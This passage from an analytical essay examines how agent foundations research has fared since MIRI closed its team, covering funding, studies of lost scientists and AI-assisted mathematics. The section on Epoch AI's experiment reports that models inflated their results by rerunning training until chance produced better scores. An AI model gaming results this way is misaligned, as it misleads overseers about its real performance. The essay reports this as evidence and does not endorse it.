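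Academic game theorists make up the largest group in the table. The review estimates that about 10 FTEs work on theory for aligning several AI systems with one another. It names Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, whose simulating program can do much of what FairBot does, among them. Interest is growing quickly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places, 35 per cent more than the year before. But some of the new work, though it shares a topic with 1980s economics research on cooperation between programs, is probably a different kind of research. One of the new fellows will study the circuits that let AI agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents to catch collusion.

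### Money from the British government

Two British public bodies now support this research. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, had an alignment team that ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million grant programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds speculative science. The Institute has funded AIXI Labs, ARIA has funded Dovetail, and both have funded the learning-theoretic agenda. The share of the £30 million that went to agent foundations is not public.

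MIRI's leaders once expected that nobody else would pay for this kind of work, and for most of MIRI's history they were nearly right. The two agencies' grants are fairly good evidence against a strong version of that view. But the agencies had their own reasons for making those grants. The Institute was founded in 2023, before MIRI closed its team, and both agencies also fund plenty of work that MIRI never did, such as proofs that a method of supervising AI will be safe given enough data and training.

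Public money also comes with conditions. *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026), a listing for Dovetail's latest round, requires applicants to live in the UK and be allowed to work there. The fellowship lasts ten weeks and pays £36,000 a year, in proportion to hours worked. It suits a British mathematics graduate who wants to try the subject, but it wouldn't have helped most of the people who lost their jobs in Berkeley.

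### Which of the four problems still have people

Sorting the groups by the problems in *Embedded Agency* takes some judgement, since few groups describe their work in those terms. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic". He wrote his agenda as a set of linked pages because he found it hard to present in order.

More groups work on embedded world-models than on any other topic. Kosoy's partial hypotheses suit an agent that is smaller than its world. The AIXI researchers and Alexander Meulemans's group at Google study agents that are part of their world. Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat study which concepts such an agent would use, and Dovetail studies when an agent must have a model of the world. These groups don't agree about what the problem is. Demski and Garrabrant used AIXI as an example of an agent that isn't embedded. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series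 of posts by Wyeth, proposes to state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within the theory of AIXI. Wyeth expects that many of them can be fixed within that theory or never arise in practice.

Some people doubt that AIXI is the right model to repair. A reader of the AIXI Labs announcement argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem because it treats reward as something to collect. Developers use reward as a signal of what they want and keep to training methods in which the signal works. On this view, a good theory would start from a machine trying to work out what a person wants. If the reader is right, AIXI Labs could make steady progress on embedded world-models without achieving what MIRI's theory was meant to achieve.

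Several groups also work on decision theory. Resolution's team is looking for better foundations for game theory, and Kosoy is working on counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. Most of the people in the field are university researchers, but they mainly study how several agents should deal with one another. The puzzle of the agent that takes five dollars because it can prove something about its own choice is about a single agent reasoning about itself, and few people outside Kosoy's laboratory and the former MIRI team seem to be paid to work on it.

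Robust delegation covers two problems, and more people work on the first than the second. The first is how to hand a goal to a machine and keep the ability to correct it. Quite a few people study this, including AIXI Labs, which is developing cautious variants of AIXI, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Jeremy Gillen also studied it, more or less alone, until he joined Resolution. The AI Security Institute's alignment team worked on a version of it too, asking whether people can supervise a cleverer system by having AI systems debate each other. The second problem is the old Löbian one of how an agent can trust its later self. The review lists only Demski as working on this, leaving out his part-time collaborators. Kosoy thinks her work on agents that reason about their own thinking would also lead to a theory of self-improvement, and AIXI Labs lists something similar among its open questions,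 but it isn't the main project for either.

No agent-foundations group has subsystem alignment as its main subject. None of the three projects Gillen announced for Resolution's team is about it, although he counts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on how training can produce a program with goals of its own, as part of the tradition the team wants to continue. Among theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center's comes closest, because a hidden sub-goal is one of the things that could make a network behave in an extreme way. Far more people look for hidden goals by running experiments on existing networks. Their work may be a good substitute for the theory, but it could also fail on a system clever enough to hide what it is doing, and there would then be no theory to fall back on.

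Most outside effort has gone to problems that another discipline already had tools for. Learning theorists can work on world-models, and game theorists can work on cooperation. For self-trust, the only such discipline is mathematical logic, and logicians have shown little interest. In 2023 Ammann and colleagues discussed getting many people with different kinds of expertise to think about agency, partly because so few person-hours had gone into it. Something like this is now happening on a small scale, so agent foundations in the broad sense depends much less on MIRI's old team than agent foundations in the narrow sense does.

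### Did anyone come because MIRI left?

Most of the outside groups existed before June 2024, so they are background effort. Kosoy's laboratory dates from 2017, and Hutter's theory is as old as MIRI. Orthogonal, which started in 2023, expected significant progress within "months to years" on its own formal approach to alignment. By 2025 it had one person, and its approach was no longer among the review's nine theory agendas. Background effort can shrink as well as grow, so forecasters who count on an existing small group to continue should allow for that.

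It is harder to tell whether Dovetail counts as a replacement. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives its founding year as 2022, which is about when Altair began research. He first advertised for fellows in September 2024, three months after MIRI announced the closure, and named the group only later. That timing fits replacement, but his explanation for starting the fellowship does not. In its report on the fellowship, Dovetail says that he had far more problems than he could work on himself, and that an earlier project for AI Safety Camp had been a first experiment in leading other people. He had also been a MIRI fellow, according to Dovetail's page about its members, so he is not a good example of someone discovering the subject without MIRI.

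AIXI Labs and Resolution both started in 2026. AIXI Labs wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous and develop ways to make agents safer. It describes its longer-term aim of clearing up confusion about intelligence as "not so different from MIRI's (historical) research mission", but it doesn't say that MIRI's departure left a gap for it to fill. Resolution's founders were reacting to the AI companies. They argue that the companies' experiments alone are unlikely to justify confidence in advance, and that no large organisation in alignment concentrated on theory.

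People don't always state or know their motives, so I also compared headcounts. In 2024 the outside groups had about five full-time equivalents: two at CORAL, one at Orthogonal and, by Altair's estimate, two in his group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that technical AI safety as a whole grew by 21 per cent a year. At that rate, the outside groups would have had about six by 2025 if MIRI's closure had made no difference. They had eight. If the two extra people came because MIRI had left, outsiders replaced two of its ten researchers.

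Those two extra people may come from counting part-time fellows as full-time. Dovetail's five FTEs appear to be Altair and his four fellows, but the fellows worked part-time. By mid-February 2025, after roughly three months, they had worked about 1,000 hours together, while four full-time people would have worked about 2,000. Measured by hours, the fellows were equivalent to two full-time researchers, which gives Dovetail three. The total for the field then falls to six, which is what ordinary growth would give, and the replacement fraction for outsiders falls to zero.

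The estimate could also be too low. Only four members of MIRI's last team are easy to identify, and if it had five, two newcomers would be a replacement fraction of 0.4. With numbers this small, one hire or resignation changes the fraction considerably. But all of these figures are well below one, and the reasons people gave for starting their groups suggest a value towards the lower end. Nearly all the replacement so far has come from MIRI's own former researchers.

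An FTE count also gives a beginner the same weight as an expert. Dovetail found that it takes about three months to introduce someone to the subject, which was roughly the length of its first fellowship. The fellows produced some explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research, though slow progress is normal in this field. The four fellows might be able to replace the people who proved the logical induction theorem in ten years, if someone funds them, but they cannot do so now.

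The fellowship also gives some idea of how many people would work in agent foundations if there were jobs. Altair had 14 applicants, interviewed four and accepted three. The fourth place went to someone from his earlier project. The applicants were clearly split between people already attached to agent foundations and people applying for anything to do with AI. He was impressed by their quality and wished he had more money to offer them. A shortage of funds was therefore holding back at least a few people in this part of the field, which is a reason to think that a donor could have funded some replacement research in 2024.

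### More money, in fewer places

Funding changed abruptly in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch of Resolution in June, under its first name, Sequent. It hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million initially. Coefficient Giving then gave it $108 million, with another $52 million to follow if it hires well and needs the computing power. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years across all its subjects, which include agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and the supervision of AI by debate.

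Kosoy's appeal for a third researcher, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, raised nothing. This may reflect Manifund more than her work, since she had five other sources of money. At $400,000 a year for two people, the third researcher would have cost about $200,000 a year, or roughly 0.2% of Resolution's first $108 million. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside groups and says it will encourage funders to support smaller organisations.

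Resolution's founders also acknowledged that their plans could hurt other groups, because the field is short of experienced researchers and Resolution would compete for them. Its creation also took people from the AI Security Institute, which had been funding theory. At launch, Resolution had no plans to take on researchers who still needed a lot of mentoring. Gillen later promised places for juniors, which makes this less of a problem for agent foundations.

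Some of the newer work is moving away from MIRI's old questions. Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may come quite soon, and is turning from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct work on safety. AIXI Labs plans to do more experiments, starting with its next round of fellowships. Dovetail's work is still purely mathematical, and in April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) was advertising Dovetail's fellowships to mathematicians, with no AI safety experience required.

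The 2025 review lists only Gillen under an agenda on corrigibility and only Demski under one on tiling agents, and both are now on the same team at Resolution. Most of the people working on the narrow programme therefore depend once more on a single organisation, which has a single funder.

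## What happens in other sciences when a group or a leading scientist is lost?

The closure of MIRI's team was a single event, and no similar team stayed open for comparison. Other sciences have lost hundreds of leading researchers and had hundreds of funding gaps, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Economists have used these events to measure how other researchers responded. Most compare the change among affected researchers with the change among similar researchers who were unaffected. If a scientist's co-authors publish 10 per cent less after her death, while similar researchers who lost no co-author publish 3 per cent less over the same years, the death accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points.

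MIRI's closure was more like a lapsed grant than a scientist's death. When a grant runs out, the researchers lose their funding but can carry on if someone else will pay them. When a professor dies, her field usually keeps her post and the public money that paid for her research. Studies of deaths are still useful because they show who takes up a subject and who drops it when its leading figure stops.

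### The colleagues left behind

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent co-author was still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by how often each journal was cited, fell by 8.2 per cent. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, it fell by about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of a recovery.

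Two findings count against the explanation that research teams had lost a member whose skills they needed. On average, the co-authors had last published with the dead scientist nine years earlier, and the closest collaborators lost little more than the casual ones. It also made no clear difference whether the dead scientist had sat on a government funding panel, had trained the co-author, or had worked at the same institution.

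Output fell by about 17 per cent among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's, compared with 6 or 7 per cent among the rest. These figures follow from the paper's table of estimates, but in the text Azoulay and colleagues give 12.2 per cent for the closest quarter. The gap between the two groups is only just statistically significant, but it fits their conclusion that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

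Waldinger studied a much larger loss, in subjects closer to agent foundations. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), he followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. He did, however, report in a 2009 draft that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

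Both economists' results suggest that losing a nearby colleague does researchers little harm, while losing someone they worked with on the same ideas does more.

The dismissals harmed departments more than the individuals who stayed in them. Waldinger later compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and output was still lower decades later. Losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing a star did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that has lost its stars can therefore keep declining as it makes weaker appointments, even if everyone who stayed works as well as before.

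MIRI's closure did less harm to people who used its ideas than a scientist's death would, because others could still learn from its researchers. The effect on recruitment is harder to dismiss, since newcomers could not get jobs alongside those researchers for the next two years.

### Who takes over the subject?

The co-authors' losses don't show what happened to the subjects the dead scientists had led, because other people might have taken them up. To find out, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used software from the US National Library of Medicine to find the papers most similar in content, and treated each set as a small subfield. They then compared 3,076 of these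 subfields with 31,142 whose leading scientist was still alive.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though a rise of that size could be due to chance.

The counts leave out the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so a rise does not mean that the subfield did better without its star. Suppose other people would have written 100 papers in the subfield and the star 10. A 5 per cent rise gives five extra papers, which replace half of the star's work. If the star would have written only five, they replace all of it. To get a replacement fraction from the study, we would need to know how much the dead scientists would have published.

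The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and few came from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited only work from outside the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited any work inside it did not rise. Judged by citations, the new work was also unusually good. The number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, and the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase.

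Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hadn't entered earlier because they didn't want to compete with someone so eminent. The stars probably didn't keep them out by controlling grants and journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star in the more-cited half. In the less-cited half it rose by about 4 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Outsiders also seem to have entered less often where the surviving collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over funding, though the evidence for this is weaker.

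Agent foundations had a dominant organisation, and some people may have stayed away because of it. MIRI's programme had also been losing momentum for several years, as had the star's work in the biomedical subfields that grew most after a death. But the obstacle Dewey found in 2017 was doubt that the work would help, not reluctance to compete with MIRI. A biologist who has been avoiding an eminent rival already thinks the subject is important and may enter when the rival dies, but a computer scientist who thinks the Löbian problem doesn't matter has no more reason to work on it after MIRI leaves.

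Outsiders who do arrive may not continue the same programme. In biomedicine, they worked on the same questions with different ideas. If the same happened in agent foundations, it would help the field in the broad sense more than in the narrow one. New ideas might not always be an improvement. The 2019 study acknowledges that a young field may benefit for a time from leaders who hold it to shared assumptions and methods.

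The newcomers' total output did not rise when they entered a dead star scientist's subfield, so they were publishing less elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher who left another branch of AI safety to replace someone at MIRI would do less work in that branch, so the value of her move would depend on what she had been doing before.

### When the money stops and the people remain

In American biomedicine, the standard grant for an independent laboratory is the R01, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually awards for four or five years at a time. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only R01 grants that the NIH renewed, so every laboratory in the study eventually got its money. About a fifth of them waited more than 30 days for it, for instance because the federal budget was late or the NIH had wanted a revised application. Half of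 these gaps lasted 88 days or less.

Tham and his co-authors used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that depended on one R01 grant. A gap in that funding made them 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent, and the effect lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), the increase was 6.1 percentage points. The study found no such effect on professors, whose long contracts protect them.

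About half of the people who lost American jobs this way seem to have left the country, and about 87 per cent published less than before. Those who still worked in the United States earned 20 per cent less than similar people in laboratories without a gap, so they generally hadn't left for better jobs.

There is little sign that the laboratories that had to wait were worse to begin with. They had published slightly more than the others before the gap, and the results hold after accounting for how many times each laboratory resubmitted its application.

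The study also covers about 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01. Funding gaps had no detectable effect on their careers, presumably because the head of the laboratory could pay them from another grant. Kosoy's laboratory has some of this protection because it has several small funders. Resolution's team relies on one funder, but the grant is large enough that a late payment should do less harm than it would to a laboratory funded by a single R01.

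Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, perhaps because people start looking for work as soon as they are unsure of their salaries. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had taken a new job before the money arrived. A funder who wanted to spare Demski his months of uncertainty would therefore have had to act before MIRI's team closed.

A funding gap is still much milder than a closure. The laboratories kept their leaders, buildings and research plans, and the money eventually came. MIRI's researchers had no grant on its way and no team to return to. But most people in the laboratories that faced a gap did not leave. If a gap drives out six of every hundred students or postdocs, the other 94 either stay or would have left anyway.

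### What it takes to move people to a new subject

A funder could offer the money to other researchers instead of rescuing the original ones. The NIH does something similar when it invites applications for research on a topic it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, and found that even a small change takes a substantial amount.

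Scientists mostly applied when the topic was already close to their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose past work was most similar to the topic had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. Larger budgets also attracted applicants, but had a much smaller effect.

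The price of getting a scientist to change direction is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on an economics blog, quotes a draft in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a move of this size "qualitatively small". ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, summarised another version of the work, in which the premium was about 65 per cent. The abstract of the published paper gives no amount. Using either figure in a budget would be unwise.

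The dollar amounts wouldn't apply to mathematicians. A biologist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, animals and staff, whereas a logician can start with a few books. But she will still need time to learn the subject, and her first results may be poor. Undark (2025) describes a study of about 30 million papers and patents from 1970 to 2020, which found that scientists fared worse when they moved outside their expertise. This seems to conflict with the excellent papers that outsiders wrote after a star's death. The most likely explanation is that those outsiders chose when to move and had useful ideas to bring, while the larger study also includes people who moved for weaker reasons.

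Outsiders who have taken up agent foundations also prefer problems close to their own disciplines. A funder who wanted more research on self-trust would probably do best to approach either logicians or new graduates, who have no established research programme to abandon. Dovetail is trying the second option with its fellowships for mathematicians.

Such a funder would also have to keep paying. According to ACSH, Myers's draft found that the NIH's targeted grants increased publications by 16 to 24 per cent, but many of the scientists returned to their main interests when the grants ended. If a funder pays five mathematicians to study self-trust for two years, it may get ten researcher-years and no lasting replacement for the team that closed. The funder could hope that one or two of them come to find the problem interesting.

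### Which findings apply to a few dozen people?

The finding that outsiders move into a field after a star scientist dies applies least well to agent foundations. American medical schools and teaching hospitals employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and the NIH has a budget of tens of billions of dollars a year. When an eminent biologist dies, many people have the training and money to move into the subject. Agent foundations has few such people, and until recently it had little money for them.

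There were about five full-time equivalents outside MIRI in 2024. A rise of 8.6 per cent would add 0.4 of a person, while the closure removed ten, giving a replacement fraction from outsiders of about 0.04. The actual headcounts are too rough to confirm this prediction, but they don't suggest that outsiders made up for the loss of the team.

The balance between collaborators and everyone else matters as well. If collaborators do a share c of the remaining work, the biomedical percentages imply a change in total output of

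0.086(1 − c) − 0.207c.

If collaborators do 11 per cent of the remaining work, as in biomedicine, the total rises by about 5 per cent. If they do more than about 29 per cent, it falls. Most people working on MIRI's narrow programme have been MIRI employees, associates or students, so the programme would have shrunk if they had responded to the closure as biologists respond to the death of a leading collaborator.

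They didn't have to respond that way, because their colleagues were still alive, so the formula's estimate for them is too pessimistic. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields where people work in very small teams, such as pure mathematics. They also suggest that change may come more easily in such fields, because a newcomer doesn't need access to a large laboratory. A newcomer to agent foundations needs an interest in the problems and someone to pay her, but no laboratory.

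Replacement can also be slow. In biomedicine, outsiders' extra papers took about five years to make up fully for what the collaborators had stopped publishing. If the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was right, a five-year delay would have used up more than half of the nine years available.

The finding about funding gaps applies best to agent foundations. It concerns what people do when their own salaries stop, so it doesn't depend on the size of the field or on how many outsiders are waiting to enter. A closure also cuts off funding, so a funding gap is more like what happened at MIRI than a scientist's death is. The finding implies that established researchers will tend to stay and that people early in their careers will leave first. This is consistent with what happened after June 2024, when four experienced members of the old team continued or came back and newcomers had the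 hardest time finding paid positions.

Even here the comparison is imperfect, because the professors in the NIH study had university contracts, while MIRI's researchers did not and were closer to postdocs in job security. MIRI's researchers may have persisted more because of their interest in the work and donations from supporters than because of anything the study measured. The numbers are also too small to test, since an increase of 6 percentage points among ten people is just over half a person.

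The two fields also differ in what researchers can earn if they leave. Biomedical staff who lost their funding and stayed in American jobs earned less than those whose grants arrived on time. An agent-foundations researcher may be able to earn far more at an AI company than a small nonprofit can pay. If funding stops, that researcher has a stronger reason to leave than a biologist does, and a later grant would have to compete with her new salary to bring her back.

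## Could AI systems do the work instead?

So far all the possible replacements have been people. If AI systems could soon do the research cheaply, it would matter much less how few people want to do it. Suppose a team would prove a theorem about self-trust in 2028, and nobody outside the team would prove it before 2045. The team then brings the theorem forward by 17 years. If an AI system would prove it in 2029, the team brings it forward by only one. In general, the time a team gains is

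min(T_people, T_AI) − T_team,

where each T is the date by which other people, an AI system or the team would have the result.

The same calculation applies to research the field has already lost. If MIRI's old team would have proved a result in 2025 and an AI system proves it in 2027, the team's closure delayed the result by two years, even if no other person would have proved it this century.

AI systems could take over some parts of this work sooner than others. A researcher in agent foundations chooses a question, looks for a definition that captures it, and proves theorems about what she has defined. AI systems have become extremely good at proving theorems, but the evidence on how well they choose questions and find definitions is more mixed.

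### Proving theorems

In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, but it found a new result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the conjecture. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

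Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. The subject is closer to agent foundations than prime numbers are, since MIRI's researchers often worked on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do.

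Resolution, the nonprofit that now employs MIRI's former researchers, has used AI on mathematics it needs for alignment. A curve or surface given by polynomial equations can have sharp points or places where it crosses itself. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that one can always replace such a shape with a smooth one that matches it everywhere except at those places. Mathematicians call this resolving the shape's singularities. Singular learning theory, one of Resolution's subjects, uses this theorem to study how neural networks learn.

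Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution got AI agents to write out the proof in enough detail for a computer to check. A researcher first worked with agents on a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that divided the published argument into small steps. One agent then directed others that did the mathematics, wrote the code and managed the project. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Eight months of Kosoy's third researcher would have cost about the same. Resolution has since used the code to extend parts of singular learning theory.

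The agents were working from a 60-year-old proof, and a person had decided that it was worth the money. But agent foundations also has problems that are precise enough to hand over to AI systems. One, from Levine's list of open questions, is how high the limit on proof length must be before two FairBots cooperate. A donor who wanted that question answered should probably pay for computing time before paying for a logician.

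### What Lean checks

Resolution's agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and so did Alpöge and Claude. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the code. This is a much stricter test than asking a second AI system whether an argument looks convincing, and it means that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

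Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post shows two lines of code that seem to state this for all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the code states something false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

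The code released with a mathematics paper may not include the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

A person who knows Lean can usually check a statement quickly if, like the Riemann hypothesis, it relies only on Mathlib, a library of definitions that human experts have carefully checked. But an AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. As of November, the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

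Formalising new definitions can take longer than formalising proofs, even for experts. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician who has worked on Lean for years, recalled a project in which volunteers formalised the eight-page main argument in six months. It took over a year to formalise another ten lines, which connected that argument to more advanced objects, some of them not yet in Lean's library. Buzzard has always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions.

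In agent foundations, most of the important definitions are new. In 2013, for example, Steinhardt proposed an agent that must always obey the shutdown signal. The proof assistant Lean could verify that such an agent shuts down whenever the signal arrives, but the theorem would also be true of an agent that prevents people from sending the signal. Yudkowsky noticed this because he knew the purpose of the definition, which is not something Lean checks.

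### Inventing a method

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI systems can do more of the research themselves. In the first, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent something as good as a recent training technique in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

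On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after allowing for that the figure was 15 per cent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that failed to improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models didn't match the human technique, even though their training data probably included descriptions of it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. They add that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

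AI systems did much better in a study where they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small AI models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each kind had three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

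(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

If a model tells the truth under pressure 40 per cent of the time and training raises this to 85 per cent, the method has closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent (45 of 60 points). The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on several tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test got zero.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

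The comparison favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and learned from the results, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the distance on deception and human proposals closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with people building the tests and refining what the agents find.

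The agents relied heavily on published work. When they worked on flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used a single known technique, and the score fell from 29 to 21 per cent when the experimenters removed the initial literature survey in one run. The literature on self-trust is tiny, so agents would have much less to build on.

Success on a test also doesn't guarantee success outside it. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude beat human researchers at getting a weak AI model to train a stronger one, but The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when the company tried the method in production.

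### Nobody has a score for definitions

Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise, and most agent-foundations research is like this. In *Agent foundations*, Altair explains that the agents he cares about don't exist yet, so researchers can't judge a theory of them by testing its predictions, as they would in science. They can prove that the theory follows from its axioms, but it also has to be right about real agents, and a proof can't show that the axioms describe them.

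Logical induction illustrates the difficulty. Once Garrabrant and his colleagues had the condition that no trader should make unlimited profits at limited risk, they could ask precisely whether any program could meet it. An AI system of late 2026 could plausibly have answered that question in days. But first somebody had to think of the condition and see that it was the right one. They judged this partly by how many other properties followed from it, and partly by their sense of what good reasoning about mathematics should look like. An AI system could generate a thousand rival conditions in an afternoon, but the field has no test for ranking them.

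Choosing the question is a large part of research in other fields too. When a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of research problems for AI systems, they pointed out that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, a remark that Anthropic (2026) repeated. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that AI systems at the leading companies now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

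Perhaps AI systems will acquire this judgement too, as they acquired the ability to prove theorems. MIRI could help test this with the results it has kept private since 2018, which no model has been trained on. It could give a model the problem as it stood before one of those results and see whether the model arrives at the same definition or a better one. This would apply Epoch's experiment to agent foundations. People who know the subject would have to judge the answers, and a single success would be only weak evidence.

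### How the theorists use AI

The 2026 discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* contains the fullest account from someone doing this kind of work. One reply, evidently by Wentworth, describes his work with Lorell, who tries to hand something to an AI model about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding relevant known facts. Occasionally they combined several such facts to complete a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. They also wrote useful code, and had recently begun to speed up coding dramatically. For new theory they were "almost always useless", producing relevant words that made no sense together.

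Somebody asked whether the latest models were any different, and was told that the pair were still testing them and that the models had certainly improved at what earlier ones already did fairly well. The person asking had noticed no significant difference but admitted to getting lazy about checking.

Gillen and his colleagues joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up their research, but he isn't sure how much it will help.

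These are the impressions of a few people, and they predate the November proofs. They may also go out of date quickly. In November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. What theorists found in mid-2026 is not enough to support a forecast that AI will be unable to invent good definitions in 2028.

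Until then, AI could make a human theorist more valuable. If it does a share p of her work almost instantly, she finishes projects 1/(1 − p) times as fast, or twice as fast if p is 0.5 and ten times as fast if p is 0.9. If few other people can do the rest of her work, the field loses more results each year when she leaves than it would have lost before. Closing a team of good theorists in 2027 could therefore lose the field more research than closing the same team in 2024, unless AI can soon do the rest of their work too.

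### Does the same discount apply to all alignment research?

People often argue against funding one particular kind of research because they expect AI systems to do it later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that they have to apply this reasoning to all research. The post discusses s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. Some people had argued that research on s-risks makes little difference, because aligned AI systems can do it if alignment succeeds, and there is little hope anyway if alignment fails. But the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team, and part of Anthropic's, was to have AI systems do alignment research too, so the same reasoning would apply to alignment research.

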